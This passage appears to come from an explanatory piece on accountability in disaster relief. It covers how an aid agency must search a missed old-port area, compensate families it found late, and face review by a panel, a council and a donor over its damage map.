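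The agency has to move the old port up the list, send the teams, and tell residents in every neighbourhood what it has changed and why. Families it finds late should receive what they would have received on time, including missed cash payments. This is why the agreement kept back a third of the supplies. If the agency had given everything to the flagged homes in the first week, it would have no tents left for the 1,600 families identified by the search.

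Somebody other than the agency must also judge whether it kept its word. In this district, the panel and the council check after ten days whether the agency has done what it agreed to do. If the search has not happened, the panel can bar the agency from using the map for any further ranking, and the donor has to respond. Cutting off the agency's money might hurt the families who are still waiting, so the donor would do better to pay another organisation to do the search.

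In December, after the season, the panel meets the agency again and can refuse the map for the following year. The panel might reasonably keep the map, since it found 3,400 damaged homes in two days, but could insist that next time the agency treat the whole old port as unknown until someone has walked through it.
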